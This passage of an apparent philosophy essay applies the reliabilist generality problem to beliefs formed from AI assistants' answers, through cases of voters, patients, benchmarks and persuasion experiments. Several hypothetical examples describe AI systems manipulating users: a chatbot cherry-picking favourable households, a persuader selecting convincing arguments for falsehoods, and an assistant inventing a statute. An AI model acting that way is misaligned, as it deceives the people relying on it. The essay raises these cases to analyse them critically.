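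Lyons counts the weight that someone gives to a cue as a parameter, so employers who began to give the letters less weight changed their method. They could do this because they had the workers' records to judge by. The change also hurt workers who wrote without the tool, since a well-matched letter now helped them less too. A careful AI system may face the same problem if readers learn to ignore confident prose, unless the system gives them something better to judge by.

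## The view that the method is reasoning from the argument offered

Confident prose is a poor sign of truth, but an AI system can also give readers an argument. Maya's assistant, for example, quoted a postmark rule and applied it to the dates of a late ballot. If the rule and the inference convinced her, her method seems to have been reasoning from premises to a conclusion, rather than trusting a system or responding to its tone. It hardly seems to matter that a machine wrote the argument.

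### Comesaña's proposal

Juan Comesaña proposed a rule in 2006 that fits this thought. He restates it in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* A person's belief that p is justified if and only if:

- the person has some evidence, E;
- the person bases the belief that p on E;
- believing that p on the basis of E is a reliable method.

E includes only what the person relies on. Suppose Maya's neighbour gets the same paragraph but reads only the word "yes". He believes that his ballot will count because the assistant says so, while Maya relies on the rule, so their methods differ even though the output was the same.

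Comesaña later added a condition to rule out beliefs that ignore inconvenient evidence. A belief is justified only if the person has no fuller body of evidence on which holding it would be unreliable. For example, someone might believe that Fred is over nine because he has grey hair, while also knowing that Fred has an illness that turns hair grey early.

Comesaña argues that every theory of justified belief needs the notion of basing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Any such theory must distinguish a juror who relies on the bank records from one who has read them but relies on the defendant's face. If rival theories can take basing for granted, reliabilists can too. In *Reliabilism, the generality problem, and the basing relation*, Demircioğlu (2019) rejects both the claim that every adequate theory needs basing and the claim that basing is enough to solve the generality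 problem.

In *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, Comesaña also requires that a person who infers one belief from others be justified in believing the premises. Jones, who identified an elm by numerology, fails this requirement because his conclusion rests partly on the belief that nine is the magic number for elms, which he has no reason to hold. Ravi fails it too, because he has no reason to trust eight-letter words.

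The requirement is harder for Maya to meet. Her inference from the rule to her ballot could hardly go wrong, but her only reason to believe the rule exists is that the assistant quoted it. For a bare answer, E is just "the AI says p", which is why Buijsman derived such a broad method from Comesaña's account. An argument that the reader hasn't checked still contains a bare answer, but as a premise instead of the conclusion. This difference can matter, because an assistant might be much more or much less accurate at quoting rules than at applying them. But Maya still depends on the assistant to have quoted the rule correctly.

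### Is the method too narrow?

Comesaña's description of the method includes the belief itself, which causes the same problem as saying that Lena's method is believing one manuscript's theorem. In *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Baker-Hytch (2018) imagines that Francis Bacon really was Shakespeare. Susan believes this because her friend Carmen, who loves conspiracy theories, told her. If Susan's method is "trusting Carmen's testimony that Shakespeare was Bacon", it can never give her a false belief, yet she plainly doesn't know that Shakespeare was Bacon.

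One response is to change how we measure reliability. Comesaña discusses a factory where one widget in every thousand is defective. Smith stamps every widget "OK" without looking and is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Jones uses a detector that errs 0.3 per cent of the time, so she is right slightly less often than Smith. But the detector reads "OK" for 99.7 per cent of good widgets and only 0.3 per cent of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of about 332. Smith's stamp has a ratio of 1, because he would have stamped a bad widget too. Comesaña suggests that if we want to say Smith isn't justified, we can require the evidence to have a high likelihood ratio.

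This also handles the case of someone who avoids grapefruit juice because a coin landed heads, since the coin would have landed heads just as often if the juice were harmless. It doesn't help with Lena's theorem, because to calculate the ratio we need the probability of the evidence if the theorem is false, and a true theorem could not have been false. Comesaña accepts that probability theory handles logical truths badly and sets them aside.

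Wallbridge (2016), in *Solving the Current Generality Problem*, gives a case that a likelihood ratio doesn't solve. Henry knows he is driving through an area full of fake barns, but he doesn't know that all the fakes are green and all the real barns red. He sees a red barn and believes that there is a red barn in the field. Wallbridge thinks Henry obviously isn't justified, since he would have been just as ready to believe in a green barn. But on Comesaña's rule, Henry's method is believing that there is a red barn because he sees what looks like one, and this never gives him a false belief. We could broaden E to a general kind of evidence, but then we would have to say which kind, which is the generality problem again.

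Wallbridge's own solution divides E into separate reasons. Suppose you see £200 on the kitchen table, and later see Tina's friend Sam arrive with an oddly shaped box and hear an electric guitar. You conclude that Tina has bought a guitar from Sam for £200. The money is your reason for thinking the price was £200, and the sound is your reason for thinking she bought a guitar. Wallbridge requires each of these ways of responding to reasons to be reliable across the other beliefs it would produce. Henry fails this requirement because "it looks like a barn" would also have led him to believe that the green fakes were barns.

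On this view, we should judge Maya's acceptance of the quoted rule separately from her reasoning about the dates. That seems right, and it shows where her weak point is. But we still have to decide whether her method is to accept rules quoted by this assistant or to accept anything that looks like a quotation from a law.

### Evidence that the reader doesn't understand

Comesaña now thinks his earlier proposal had a deeper fault. Suppose 95 per cent of leaves with a certain shape come from oaks. You see a leaf with that shape but know nothing about oaks, and the shape happens to make you 95 per cent confident that it is an oak leaf. Your confidence matches the true rate, and you based it on the evidence, but Comesaña says you were just lucky. The same goes for someone with no medical knowledge who sees a patient's symptoms and guesses the right disease.

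Suppose we say that you based your belief on the shape only if you saw why the shape mattered. Comesaña points out that a lucky hunch about why it mattered would be no better. You would have to be justified in thinking that it mattered, and we could then ask what justifies that. If we stop at evidence that supports a belief without your seeing why, we face the leaf case again. If we stop at an insight that needs no evidence, we have given up the idea that justified beliefs always rest on evidence.

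Comesaña's solution is to ask how confident it would be rational to be, given E, instead of how often E accompanies the truth. This gives the right verdict about the leaf. But Conee and Feldman required that a solution not rely on a prior judgment of the evidence, and this one does. Comesaña admits that his theory no longer explains justification in other terms, as reliabilists had hoped, and says that it is neither reliabilist nor evidentialist.

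Cases like the leaf case are common among people who read AI-written arguments. A patient might read that a drug is safe for her because "it is a weak CYP3A4 inhibitor", and believe this without knowing what the phrase means. The phrase may be excellent evidence, but it plays the same role in her belief as the shape of the leaf does in the earlier case.

### When an argument makes its source irrelevant

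For a reader who understands the argument, there is a strong case that the source stops mattering. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines that Arthur hears two surprising claims about rocks. He thinks the one from Barry, a famous geologist, is 90 per cent likely, and the one from Charles, a teenage delinquent, is 10 per cent likely. Both then give full and equally good technical arguments, and their references check out. Barry's fame should now give him at most a slight advantage. Equal credentials, however, don't make the arguments irrelevant. If David gives a good argument and Ernie, who has the same credentials, gives a bad one, Arthur should still prefer David's claim.

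Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night. The pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time when the sprinkler is on, and dry when it's off. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9 per cent. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent. Learning that it's also night doesn't change that, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler, which is said to "screen off" the night.

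Authority works in the same way, he argues. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and the arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's opinion is a sign that good arguments exist, so once you have the arguments themselves, the opinion adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

If this applied to Maya, we would not need to settle whether her assistant is right 93, 70 or 96 per cent of the time. Those rates would matter only in her neighbour's case.

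However, Yudkowsky requires that the reader know enough to follow the argument, which is otherwise just "impressive noises". The argument must also contain every step and all the support that its author took into account. Even then, he thinks authority matters a little, because an expert is more likely to know about contrary evidence, and because judging a step can take an intuition that comes only with decades of experience. One commenter on the essay objected that people rarely publish their full arguments, and often publish only a small part of what convinced them. Another pointed out that a reader who checks only part of an argument may miss a flaw that ruins it.

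Maya meets some of these conditions. She can follow the reasoning about dates without help. But while an election official would know if the state had since repealed the rule, Maya could not learn this from the quotation. So her assistant's track record on laws that change still matters, even though she understood the whole quotation.

### The argument was selected

Yudkowsky's diagram works only if true claims have better arguments than false ones. A skilled persuader can weaken that connection by finding a convincing argument for almost anything.

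Suppose a reader considers 1,000 claims, half of them true, and starts at even odds on each. An honest explainer finds a convincing argument for 90 per cent of the truths and 20 per cent of the falsehoods, so the reader is convinced of 450 truths and 100 falsehoods. Being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and should raise her confidence in a claim from 50 to about 82 per cent. Now suppose a skilled persuader finds a convincing argument for 95 per cent of the truths and 90 per cent of the falsehoods. The reader is then convinced of 475 truths and 450 falsehoods, so the ratio is about 1.06 and her confidence should rise only to about 51 per cent.

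She may feel just as sure in both cases. The persuader is even slightly better at defending truths, and for some claims, the two might give her the same argument word for word. The difference lies in what she would have read if the claim had been false. (Experiments on AI persuasion can help to show which figures are closer to reality, and philosophers can still dispute whether the selection is part of her method.)

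Selection can mislead even if every premise is true. Suppose that if a heat pump is a good buy, three quarters of the households that install it save money, and if it is a bad buy, one quarter do. Nadia asks the manufacturer's chatbot about it, and the chatbot describes five households that saved money. She could confirm every detail by telephoning them. If the chatbot had drawn the five at random from a large survey, their savings would have a likelihood ratio of 3⁵, or 243, in favor of the heat pump being a good buy. But if it looked for five households that had saved money, it would have found them whether or not the heat pump was a good buy, and the ratio is 1.

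Comesaña's condition about ignored evidence helps only if she knows how the chatbot chose the five households. If she does, her fuller evidence is "five households picked because they saved money", which barely supports buying the pump. If she doesn't, she seems to be reasoning well from good evidence, and the only thing that counts against her under the rule is how often such evidence misleads people. That frequency depends on how many sellers choose their examples this way.

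### Refusing to be convinced

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (first published in 2013), Alexander (2019) describes his experience of reading such arguments. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history in *Ages in Chaos* and found it obviously right. Then he found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not have been a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and waves from a meteor strike all at once.

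At most one of those four theories is true, so someone who believed each of them on reading it would be right at most a quarter of the time. Alexander concluded that if false arguments in a field convince him as easily as true ones, then his being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep the opinion he started with. On ancient history, he accepts what professors of archaeology believe, and he refuses to change his mind even when he agrees that a crank's argument makes sense.

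This is a way of choosing how narrowly to describe a method. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but not in fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He drew the line by noticing where his sense of being convinced had failed him, which Maya could also do if she kept a record. But most people can't tell in advance which subjects those are. Refusing to listen also has a drawback, as Alexander says, because the people who take strange arguments seriously include the few who discover that something everybody believes is wrong, as well as the terrorists. His refusal is strictly correct only if the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. With the persuader's ratio of 1.06, he should still move slightly toward an argument's conclusion.

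A participant in an online discussion of AI persuasion argued more generally that if an AI could convince any human of any belief under certain conditions, such as a calm and rational conversation, then forming beliefs under those conditions probably doesn't track the truth. We usually judge persuasion by its form, so we accept a calm conversation but call it brainwashing to keep someone awake for days. If calm conversation worked equally well for every conclusion, its calmness wouldn't protect people from false beliefs.

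Another participant noted that this is only one way for the conditions to be bad. The persuader in the calculation fails to convince people of some claims, but its arguments are still nearly worthless as evidence. Conversely, an AI that could convince anyone of anything might argue only for what is true, and then its listeners would form only true beliefs. To criticise the listeners' method, we would have to count conversations that the AI could have had but never would.

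### What checking the premises can do

The obvious reply is that a reader can check an argument's premises instead of relying on whether she feels convinced. Suppose the persuader has convincing arguments for 95 of 100 true claims and 90 of 100 false ones. The arguments for truths use only true premises, while those for falsehoods all include a false one, such as an invented statute. If the reader's check catches nine in ten of the false premises, she accepts only 9 of the 90 bad arguments. She then believes 95 truths and 9 falsehoods. Checking has raised the share of her beliefs that are true from 51 per cent to 91 per cent, which is above the 90 per cent mark.

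The result is worse if some of the bad arguments are like Nadia's. Suppose 30 of the 90 use only true premises and leave out the evidence on the other side. The check can't catch those, and it misses 6 of the remaining 60, so 36 bad arguments pass. Only 73 per cent of the reader's beliefs are true. To do better, she would have to look for what the argument omits. That is much harder than confirming what it includes, because she doesn't know what she is looking for.

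Some readers can't check the argument. The patient who doesn't know what a CYP3A4 inhibitor is could look it up, but she probably couldn't tell whether "weak" was accurate or whether a weak inhibitor was safe at her dose. She could ask the assistant to confirm its own claim, but a system that invented a fact may well repeat it. When a reader can't assess an argument, E shrinks again, to something like "the AI gave me a technical explanation that sounded right". She would do better to ask a pharmacist, but then she would be relying on authority rather than on the argument.

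### Evidence with many parts

All this assumes that a careful enough description of the evidence will give a sensible verdict. Baker-Hytch argues that for some beliefs, no description of the method gives one. He means beliefs formed by inference to the best explanation, where someone accepts a hypothesis because it explains a complicated body of evidence better than its rivals do.

His example is Richard, a historian who concludes that King Alberich freed an enslaved people called the Mythrians. A careful chronicler wrote that the slaves gained their freedom at about that time and settled in a region called Dorn. Archaeologists have found coins and pottery there with a picture of a king and the words "We thank Alberich". A hostile writer complained that Alberich gave away the kingdom's most valuable commodities, and a pamphlet of the period shows that slave-owners used that term for the Mythrians.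 Richard's conclusion is true, and it seems to count as knowledge.

But an assassin's crossbow bolt once missed Alberich by millimetres. If it had hit him before he freed anyone, the slaves would have revolted, and many would have escaped to Dorn. Richard would then have found a tomb inscription about the king's wish to free them, monuments to their freedom, and a chronicle that mentioned it. He would have wrongly concluded from this moderately good evidence that Alberich had freed them.

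Suppose we describe Richard's method as inferring the best explanation from chronicles and archaeological finds of the period, without listing the specific evidence. The case with the assassin is then a close one in which the same method produces a false belief, so his actual belief is unsafe. The description also gives his excellent evidence and the weaker evidence the same success rate, as if they justified his belief equally well.

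If we do list the evidence, as Comesaña's rule requires, the case with the assassin no longer counts and Richard's belief is safe, but only because hardly any other cases are left to count. Baker-Hytch compares this to calling a car reliable at starting when we have tested it only in a garage kept between 18 and 22 degrees, just after a mechanic has serviced it.

AI research tools often produce beliefs like Richard's. Suppose Priya asks one why the bees in her county are dying, and it concludes that a pesticide is responsible after weighing weather records, sales figures and two laboratory reports. If its search had returned slightly different documents, she might have read a weaker argument for the same conclusion. Describing her method as "believing this tool's reports" covers both the strong and the weak argument, while "believing this conclusion from these documents" may apply only once.

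Wallbridge's apparent compromise between the two, judging each reason separately, fails when many weak clues add up to a strong case. Suppose Priya's tool finds four independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. From even odds, any one of them alone would make her only 75 per cent confident. Together they have a likelihood ratio of 81, which should make her almost 99 per cent confident. If each clue had to be reliable by itself, her belief would fail the test despite being very well supported.

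We could instead group all inferences from evidence of about the same strength. This would probably give the right verdict on both Richard and Priya, but we would have to judge how strong the evidence was before we could name the method. Conee and Feldman ruled this out, though Comesaña ended up accepting it.

A reliabilist could also deny that Richard knows who freed the Mythrians, since he came so close to being wrong. But the same reply might rule out much of our other knowledge. Baker-Hytch thinks the vast majority of our scientific, historical and philosophical beliefs rest on inferences of this kind, and a small change in events would often have left us with different evidence. If he is right that no description fits such beliefs, a better rule for choosing among descriptions won't help.

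## The view that no single description is the right one

Baker-Hytch's example of the historian suggests that there may be no right description of the method for a principle to pick out, because every description may misjudge some beliefs. Philosophers who take this possibility seriously disagree about how to respond.

### Judging the evidence instead

Conee and Feldman conclude that process reliabilism looks "hopeless" unless somebody has a completely new idea about how to choose the method. They favour evidentialism instead. On this view, as Beddor (2026) states it in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, a person is justified in believing something at a given time if and only if their total evidence at that time supports it. We can apply this standard without naming a method. Smith's evidence is how the leaves look and what she knows about trees, and it supports her belief that a maple is near.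 The numerologist's count of notches doesn't support his belief about the elm.

Conee and Feldman's reply to Frederick Schmitt shows why they think methods are unnecessary. Schmitt argued that reliabilists need no general rule for picking the relevant method, since we have intuitions about which methods are relevant. When someone claims to have seen something, for example, we ask whether it was foggy. Conee and Feldman agree that fog matters, but argue that "the relevant method" is a technical term of reliabilism, and nobody has intuitions about a technical term before a theory defines it. Our intuition is that fog makes the belief less justified. If we can judge that directly, we gain little by first identifying the relevant method.

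An evidentialist would judge Maya's belief by her evidence, which was a confident paragraph, a quoted rule and whatever she had learned about how often assistants get such things wrong. If she has never heard of either the 93 or the 70 per cent figure, the evidentialist does not have to choose between them.

This approach has a drawback. Beddor notes that most evidentialists explain justification in terms of what is accessible to the person's own mind, and that Conee and Feldman take a person's ultimate evidence to be their experiences. Suppose two voters with the same background read the same paragraph, but one voter's assistant copied the rule from the statute and the other's invented it. Their beliefs are equally justified on this version of evidentialism. It would follow that the more convincingly an AI system fabricates evidence, the better justified the people it deceives are in their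 beliefs. Beddor points out that evidentialists could understand evidence differently, and argues for combining evidence and reliability in one theory.

### Why Bishop thinks everyone has the problem

Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that evidentialists haven't escaped the generality problem. He imagines a doctor, Sandra, who must judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a short set of questions about the patient's lowest blood pressure in the first 24 hours, his age and whether he has a certain fast heart rhythm. She knows that this method is more accurate than doctors' own judgments, so she follows it and concludes that he is at low risk.

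Sandra's belief seems to be justified because she knows that the questions are very reliable and that she used them. Bishop thinks any plausible theory must allow beliefs to be justified in this way. But we could describe how she formed her belief in many other ways. Reliabilists have to explain why the success rate of the questions should count, rather than the rate for one of the other descriptions, and so does anyone who treats her knowledge of the success rate as part of her evidence.

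People who cite a model's benchmark score reason as Sandra does. Suppose Hanna, a translator who knows nothing about tax, reads that a model answered 94 per cent of 1,000 tax questions correctly. She decides to rely on it for tax, asks whether she can deduct the cost of her home office, and believes the answer because she thinks the model is usually right about tax. But the answer is also about deductions and about self-employed people, and it responds to a question she typed herself, whereas the benchmark may contain only multiple-choice questions. The model could have a different success rate for each of these kinds of question.

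Bishop's character Paula shows that not every high success rate is a good defence of a belief. She spends the afternoon balancing her checkbook, which takes a few thousand simple calculations, and in the last five minutes before five o'clock she forms absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these by saying that nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five are true. If she got 3,000 calculations right and formed ten false beliefs about her future, her success rate was 99.7 per cent. Nobody would accept this defence, but Hanna's may be no better. If 940 of the benchmark questions only require the model to find the right tax band, it could get all of those right, get all 60 questions about deductions wrong, and still score 94 per cent.

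Bishop considers several ways for an evidentialist, or anyone else who explains justification by what is in the person's mind, to avoid the difficulty. One is to say that the right method is the one the person decided to use, but Paula could decide to use hers too. Another is to treat the reasoning as ordinary induction, where most beliefs formed in some way are true, so this one probably is, but Paula's reasoning has the same form.

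We could also deny that the success rate justifies anything, and say that Sandra's belief is based only on the facts about her patient. Bishop replies that she may not have studied those facts systematically, because she relies on the questions. This reply is stronger for Hanna, who has no other evidence about home offices. Bishop adds that doctors would hardly be justified in ignoring a tool they know to be more accurate than they are.

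The remaining suggestion is that some basic, as yet unstated principle of rationality makes it right to rely on Sandra's questions but wrong to rely on Paula's afternoon. Bishop finds this somewhat hypocritical, because the people suggesting it have spent decades demanding such a principle from reliabilists. If they did find one, reliabilists could use it too. He imagines a second doctor, Andres, whose mind naturally follows the same steps as Sandra's questions without his knowing it. A principle that identifies Sandra's method can't depend on her having chosen it or knowing its success rate, because Paula also chose her method and knows its success rate. So the principle should also identify the method for Andres, even though he neither chose it nor knows its success rate.

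He concludes that all plausible theories of justification "sink or swim together". The dissertation *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem* similarly argues that if reliabilists have a special duty to say which method counts, so do defenders of almost every rival theory. *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem* (2017) considers how reliabilists might answer the objection without providing a rule.

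Evidentialists have not accepted this. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that an evidentialist can explain why the beliefs in Bishop's examples are justified without facing a similar problem. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, also holds that evidentialism has no parallel difficulty, so the generality problem remains a reason to prefer evidentialism.

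An evidentialist can appeal to Paula's total evidence, which includes the facts that she was doing sums until 4:55 and that sums are no evidence about her future. She doesn't have to choose between "beliefs formed this afternoon" and "wild guesses about my life", because she knows that both descriptions apply and can see which one is informative. Likewise, Hanna shouldn't believe the model's answer if she knows that it got every question about deductions wrong, but perhaps she should if she has only the headline score and no reason to doubt it.

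Considering all your evidence works well when one piece plainly overrides another, but sometimes neither does. Suppose Hanna finds a different test, in which the model got 90 of 100 questions about deductions right but only 60 of 100 questions from self-employed people. Ten questions, like hers, were in both groups, but the testers didn't report those results separately. The published figures are consistent with the model getting all ten right or all ten wrong, so considering all her evidence doesn't settle how confident Hanna should be.

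### Hájek's reference class problem

An insurer wants to know the chance that a particular man of 50 will die within a year. The death rate for men of 50 is higher among smokers and lower among marathon runners. This man smokes and runs marathons, and too few people do both for the insurer to have useful figures. His chance of dying seems to depend on which class we put him in. Statisticians and philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem.

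Many people thought this difficulty affected only the view that probabilities are frequencies. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it also affects versions of the other main accounts, including those that treat probability as a degree of confidence. He thought some versions avoid it, but only by failing to explain adequately why probabilities should guide what we believe and do. His argument is much like Bishop's argument about justification.

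Hájek himself responds by treating conditional probabilities as basic. There is one probability that the man will die given that he smokes, and another given that he runs marathons, and these don't conflict. We go wrong only if we demand a single probability that isn't relative to anything. In the same way, Hanna can say without contradiction that the model's answer is 90 per cent likely to be right given that it concerns deductions, and 60 per cent likely given that the person asking is self-employed. But Hájek concedes that this leaves a practical question, because the insurer must charge one premium and Hanna must either claim the deduction or not.

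### Letting the purposes of the judge decide

Mark Heller thought it was unreasonable to demand a general rule for choosing the method. *Reliabilism and Relativism* (2015) explains his view with the example of a car. We can truly say that a car is reliable, even though its starting this morning can also be described as starting in the morning, starting in normal weather or starting after someone turned the key. We don't need a rule for choosing among these descriptions because the meaning of "reliable" depends on context, just as which cat we mean by "the cat is on the mat" does. Heller thought that the context in which someone evaluates a belief determines the method in the same way.

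Different people could then give different verdicts on Maya's belief, and all of them could be right. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether a company may advertise its assistant as a voting guide. Believing the assistant on voting rules leads to a true belief only 70 per cent of the time, so he says that Maya's belief isn't well formed. A developer wants to know whether last week's update damaged the answer about postmarks. She looks at the 50 rewordings, where the rate is 96 per cent, and says that the belief is well formed. Maya agrees with the developer, but she is deciding whether to keep paying for an assistant that she uses for everything, so she goes by the rate of 93 per cent.

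On a contextualist view, the regulator and the developer aren't contradicting each other, just as two people don't contradict each other if one says "I am tired" and the other says "I am not". This explains well why they look at different test results. The view is less satisfying if they are arguing in court, where each would think the other was wrong.

Conee and Feldman accept that context affects how reliable something must be to count as "reliable", but they deny that it selects a method in more than a few cases. Suppose Jones says that he can start his old car by rolling it down a hill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key. If he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, we know he means jump-starting. But when he remarks that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, he probably isn't thinking about methods. His remark is still true, so its truth can't depend on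 a method he had in mind. Olsson (2011) points out in *The Generality Problem Naturalized* that whether people would nevertheless settle on the same description is partly an empirical question.

The person judging can also be wrong about what happened. In another of Conee and Feldman's examples, Jones sees Smith identify a bird after a very brief glimpse in poor light, and says that Smith doesn't know what it is. But Smith recognised the bird by its song. Jones has a definite method in mind, but Smith used a different one. Similarly, a regulator might assume that Maya took the assistant's word when she had read the statute.

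*Reliabilism and Relativism* tries to repair Heller's view by making the judge's real purposes decisive, whatever the judge believes. It compares judging a belief to explaining an accident. Suppose a driver loses patience and crashes at a busy roundabout where crashes are common. For a jury deciding who was to blame, the best explanation is the driver's recklessness, even if the jurors never hear about it, while for a city planner it is the traffic. Similarly, the right description of a method is the one that best explains the belief for the judge's purposes. The description must also be true of the person, so the regulator can't judge Maya by a method she didn't use.

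This deals with the bird, but it comes close to giving up on a principled choice of description. The paper accepts that no formula leads from a purpose to the best explanation. People with the same purpose may therefore disagree about the description, and although one of them must be wrong, there may be no general way to show which. Purposes can also be mixed. The regulator may want both to protect voters in general and to answer a complaint about Maya's state, and these aims point to different rates.

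### Scoring a belief under several descriptions

We could also stop trying to choose a single description. In *Vector reliability*, Wunderlich (2003) proposes giving each belief a structured collection of success rates, called a vector, instead of a single number. A theory of justification then has to say which vectors are good enough. Wunderlich compares this with theories of social choice that judge how well off a society's members are without adding up their welfare. He admits that most of the work is now to find a plausible standard for the vectors.

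Maya's vector might be (93, 70, 96) for believing the assistant on any question, on voting rules and on her own question. If another voter uses a better assistant and his belief has the vector (95, 85, 97), his belief is better formed than hers under every description. The view has the advantage that we can compare these two beliefs without choosing a description. But if a third voter's belief has the vector (97, 60, 98), we can't say whether it is better or worse formed than Maya's without deciding how much each rate matters.

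It is harder still to say whether a belief is good enough. We might require every rate in the vector to reach 90 per cent, in which case Maya's belief fails because one of its rates is 70. But this standard is far too strict if we include every true description. Even Smith's belief about the maple would fail, because "identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction" is a true description of what she did and has a low rate. Requiring only one rate to reach 90 per cent would let far too many beliefs pass. Every true belief would pass, because some description of its method applies only to that one case and so has a rate of 100 per cent. Even Paula's false beliefs would pass, because at least 90 per cent of the beliefs she formed that afternoon were true.

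Going with the majority of descriptions doesn't help either. The six descriptions in Maya's table split three to three. If someone adds "believing this assistant on this question, on a weekday", which probably also has a rate of about 96 per cent, her belief passes by four to three. Adding "believing fluent text on rules, on a weekday" would restore the tie. Somebody therefore has to decide which descriptions belong on the list and when two are too similar to count separately.

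A vector theory could instead give the descriptions different weights, but it would have to keep those weights the same even when the verdict is unwelcome. Otherwise, Conee and Feldman's criticism of Schmitt would apply to it too. Schmitt proposed several constraints on which methods are relevant, and gave them more weight in some examples than in others. Conee and Feldman reply that if we may adjust the weights for each case, we could get acceptable results from absurd factors, such as how far a belief's cause is from the centre of the Earth.

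### A dachshund, a model weasel and no fixed rule for safety

Replacing reliability with safety still requires choosing a description, because the definition of safety mentions methods, as we have seen. There is a further argument that no fixed rule for distinguishing methods will give the right verdicts.

Suppose that Lucy glances across a field and believes that she sees an animal, then a moment later recognises it as a dachshund. A lifelike model of a weasel stands close by, and if she had looked slightly to the left, she would have taken that for an animal. It seems clear that she knows she is looking at an animal, since she can see that it's a dachshund. Henry, who is looking at the only real barn in an area full of fakes, doesn't know that he is looking at a barn. A good rule should therefore count Lucy's belief as safe and Henry's as unsafe.

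If "looking at something and classifying it" is one method, both beliefs are unsafe, because each person could easily have looked at the fake, and that is the wrong verdict on Lucy. Suppose instead that two beliefs come from the same method only if the experiences behind them are alike. Dachshunds don't look much like weasels, so Lucy's belief is now safe. But we can change Henry's case so that none of the fakes looks like the real barn, as Wallbridge did with red and green paint. Henry's belief is then safe too, although he still doesn't seem to know.

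If we distinguish methods by the kind of object that causes the belief, we treat Lucy and Henry alike, because a barn and a painted front differ in kind just as a dachshund and a model weasel do. We also can't say that Lucy inferred that the dachshund was an animal from its breed, since she believed it was an animal before she recognised the breed and need not have made any inference afterwards.

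Broncano-Berrocal, in *Is Safety in Danger?*, also rejects several ways of distinguishing methods, but then defends a rule that appeals to facts outside the person's mind. Zhao, in *On Relativizing the Sensitivity Condition to Belief-Formation Methods*, finds the same difficulty with a related condition called sensitivity, which requires that the person would not have believed the claim if it had been false. Broad methods still leave the condition open to counterexamples, while narrow ones make beliefs fail it trivially. This could happen because a method so narrow that it always leads to one particular belief would lead to that belief even if it were false.

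Those who want to keep safety without a fixed rule can follow Williamson and let our judgments about knowledge help decide which cases are similar enough. They can also define safety by a person's abilities instead of by methods, but we can describe an ability broadly or narrowly too. Lucy's could be an ability to recognise dogs or an ability to recognise animals. Or they can borrow Heller's idea and say that context determines which close cases matter. The model weasel might matter to someone testing how well people spot models, but not to someone who has lost a dog.

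Baumann (2005), in *Varieties of Contextualism*, gives a reason to think that context matters even after we have fixed the method. He compares two possible worlds. In one, Jack has lost his hands in an accident and the laws of nature are very different from ours. In the other, Jack is a brain in a vat and the laws are the same as ours. Baumann expects a physicist to call the vat world more similar to the actual one, and an epistemologist to say the opposite. Neither ranking is correct in itself. How close we judge a world where the Supreme Court ruled against late ballots may also depend on who is judging. A lawyer who remembers how uncertain the case was may call that world close, while a software tester who takes the law as given may never consider it.

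But Baumann is wary of making everything depend on what the speaker finds relevant, because that may end the discussion before it has really started. If the lawyer and the tester are each only reporting what matters to them, they have nothing to argue about.

### Which views can support a finding against an AI system?

Suppose the regulator wants to show that the company's assistant influenced voters illegitimately, on the grounds that they formed their beliefs in a way that doesn't tend towards truth.

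An evidentialist can support this if the voters had poor evidence, for example because they believed a bare answer from an assistant that they knew to be careless. But that seems to criticise the voters as much as the assistant. If the assistant invented a statute and presented it convincingly, the voters' evidence may have supported what they believed. The regulator then couldn't call their beliefs unjustified, and would have to object to the invention itself.

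Bishop offers no solution and says that we may have to consider what follows if there isn't one, so his argument doesn't support any finding of its own. But it does mean that the company can't dismiss the regulator's figure of 70 per cent because it depends on a choice of cases, and then reassure customers with a benchmark score that also depends on one.

Under contextualism, the regulator's finding can be true, but only relative to his purposes, so the company could truthfully deny it relative to its own. This matters less if the law specifies the finding's purpose. If that purpose is to protect people who rely on the assistant for voting information, the rate for voting rules is the natural one to use, and the company's interest in its overall rate is irrelevant. The choice of purpose still needs a political and moral defence, of a kind legislators are used to making.

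A pluralist can support a finding without choosing a purpose when every description on a reasonable list gives the same result. Suppose a cheaper assistant is right 80 per cent of the time overall, 55 per cent on voting rules and 40 per cent on Maya's question. It fails the 90 per cent standard under all three descriptions, so the company can't complain that the regulator picked the worst figure. Maya's own assistant meets the standard under some descriptions and fails it under others, so a cautious pluralist would make no finding about her belief. The regulator should publish the list before anyone runs the tests, so that neither side can keep adding descriptions until the result suits it.

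## What experiments show about which method people use

The regulator's list should include only descriptions that are true of the voters. Experimenters can test a description by changing only one feature of a message. If people become less confident when only the name of the source changes, they were relying at least partly on the source. Experimenters can test whether people rely on the style or the argument in the same way.

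### Longer and surer answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States how likely a language model's answers were to be right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied whether an answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and whether it came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For one of the three models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The answer to each question stayed the same, so neither change affected whether it was right.

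People rated answers as more likely to be right when the wording was more confident or the explanation was longer. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers compared right answers with wrong ones and counted how often a person had more confidence in the right one. People did so 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The difference between 54 and 57 per cent is too small to mean much.

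These results support the view that people respond to fluent, confident text. Wording and length seem to be parameters in Lyons's sense, because they change how readers treat an answer even when its accuracy stays the same. The results also count against Buijsman's grouping of all bare answers under one method.

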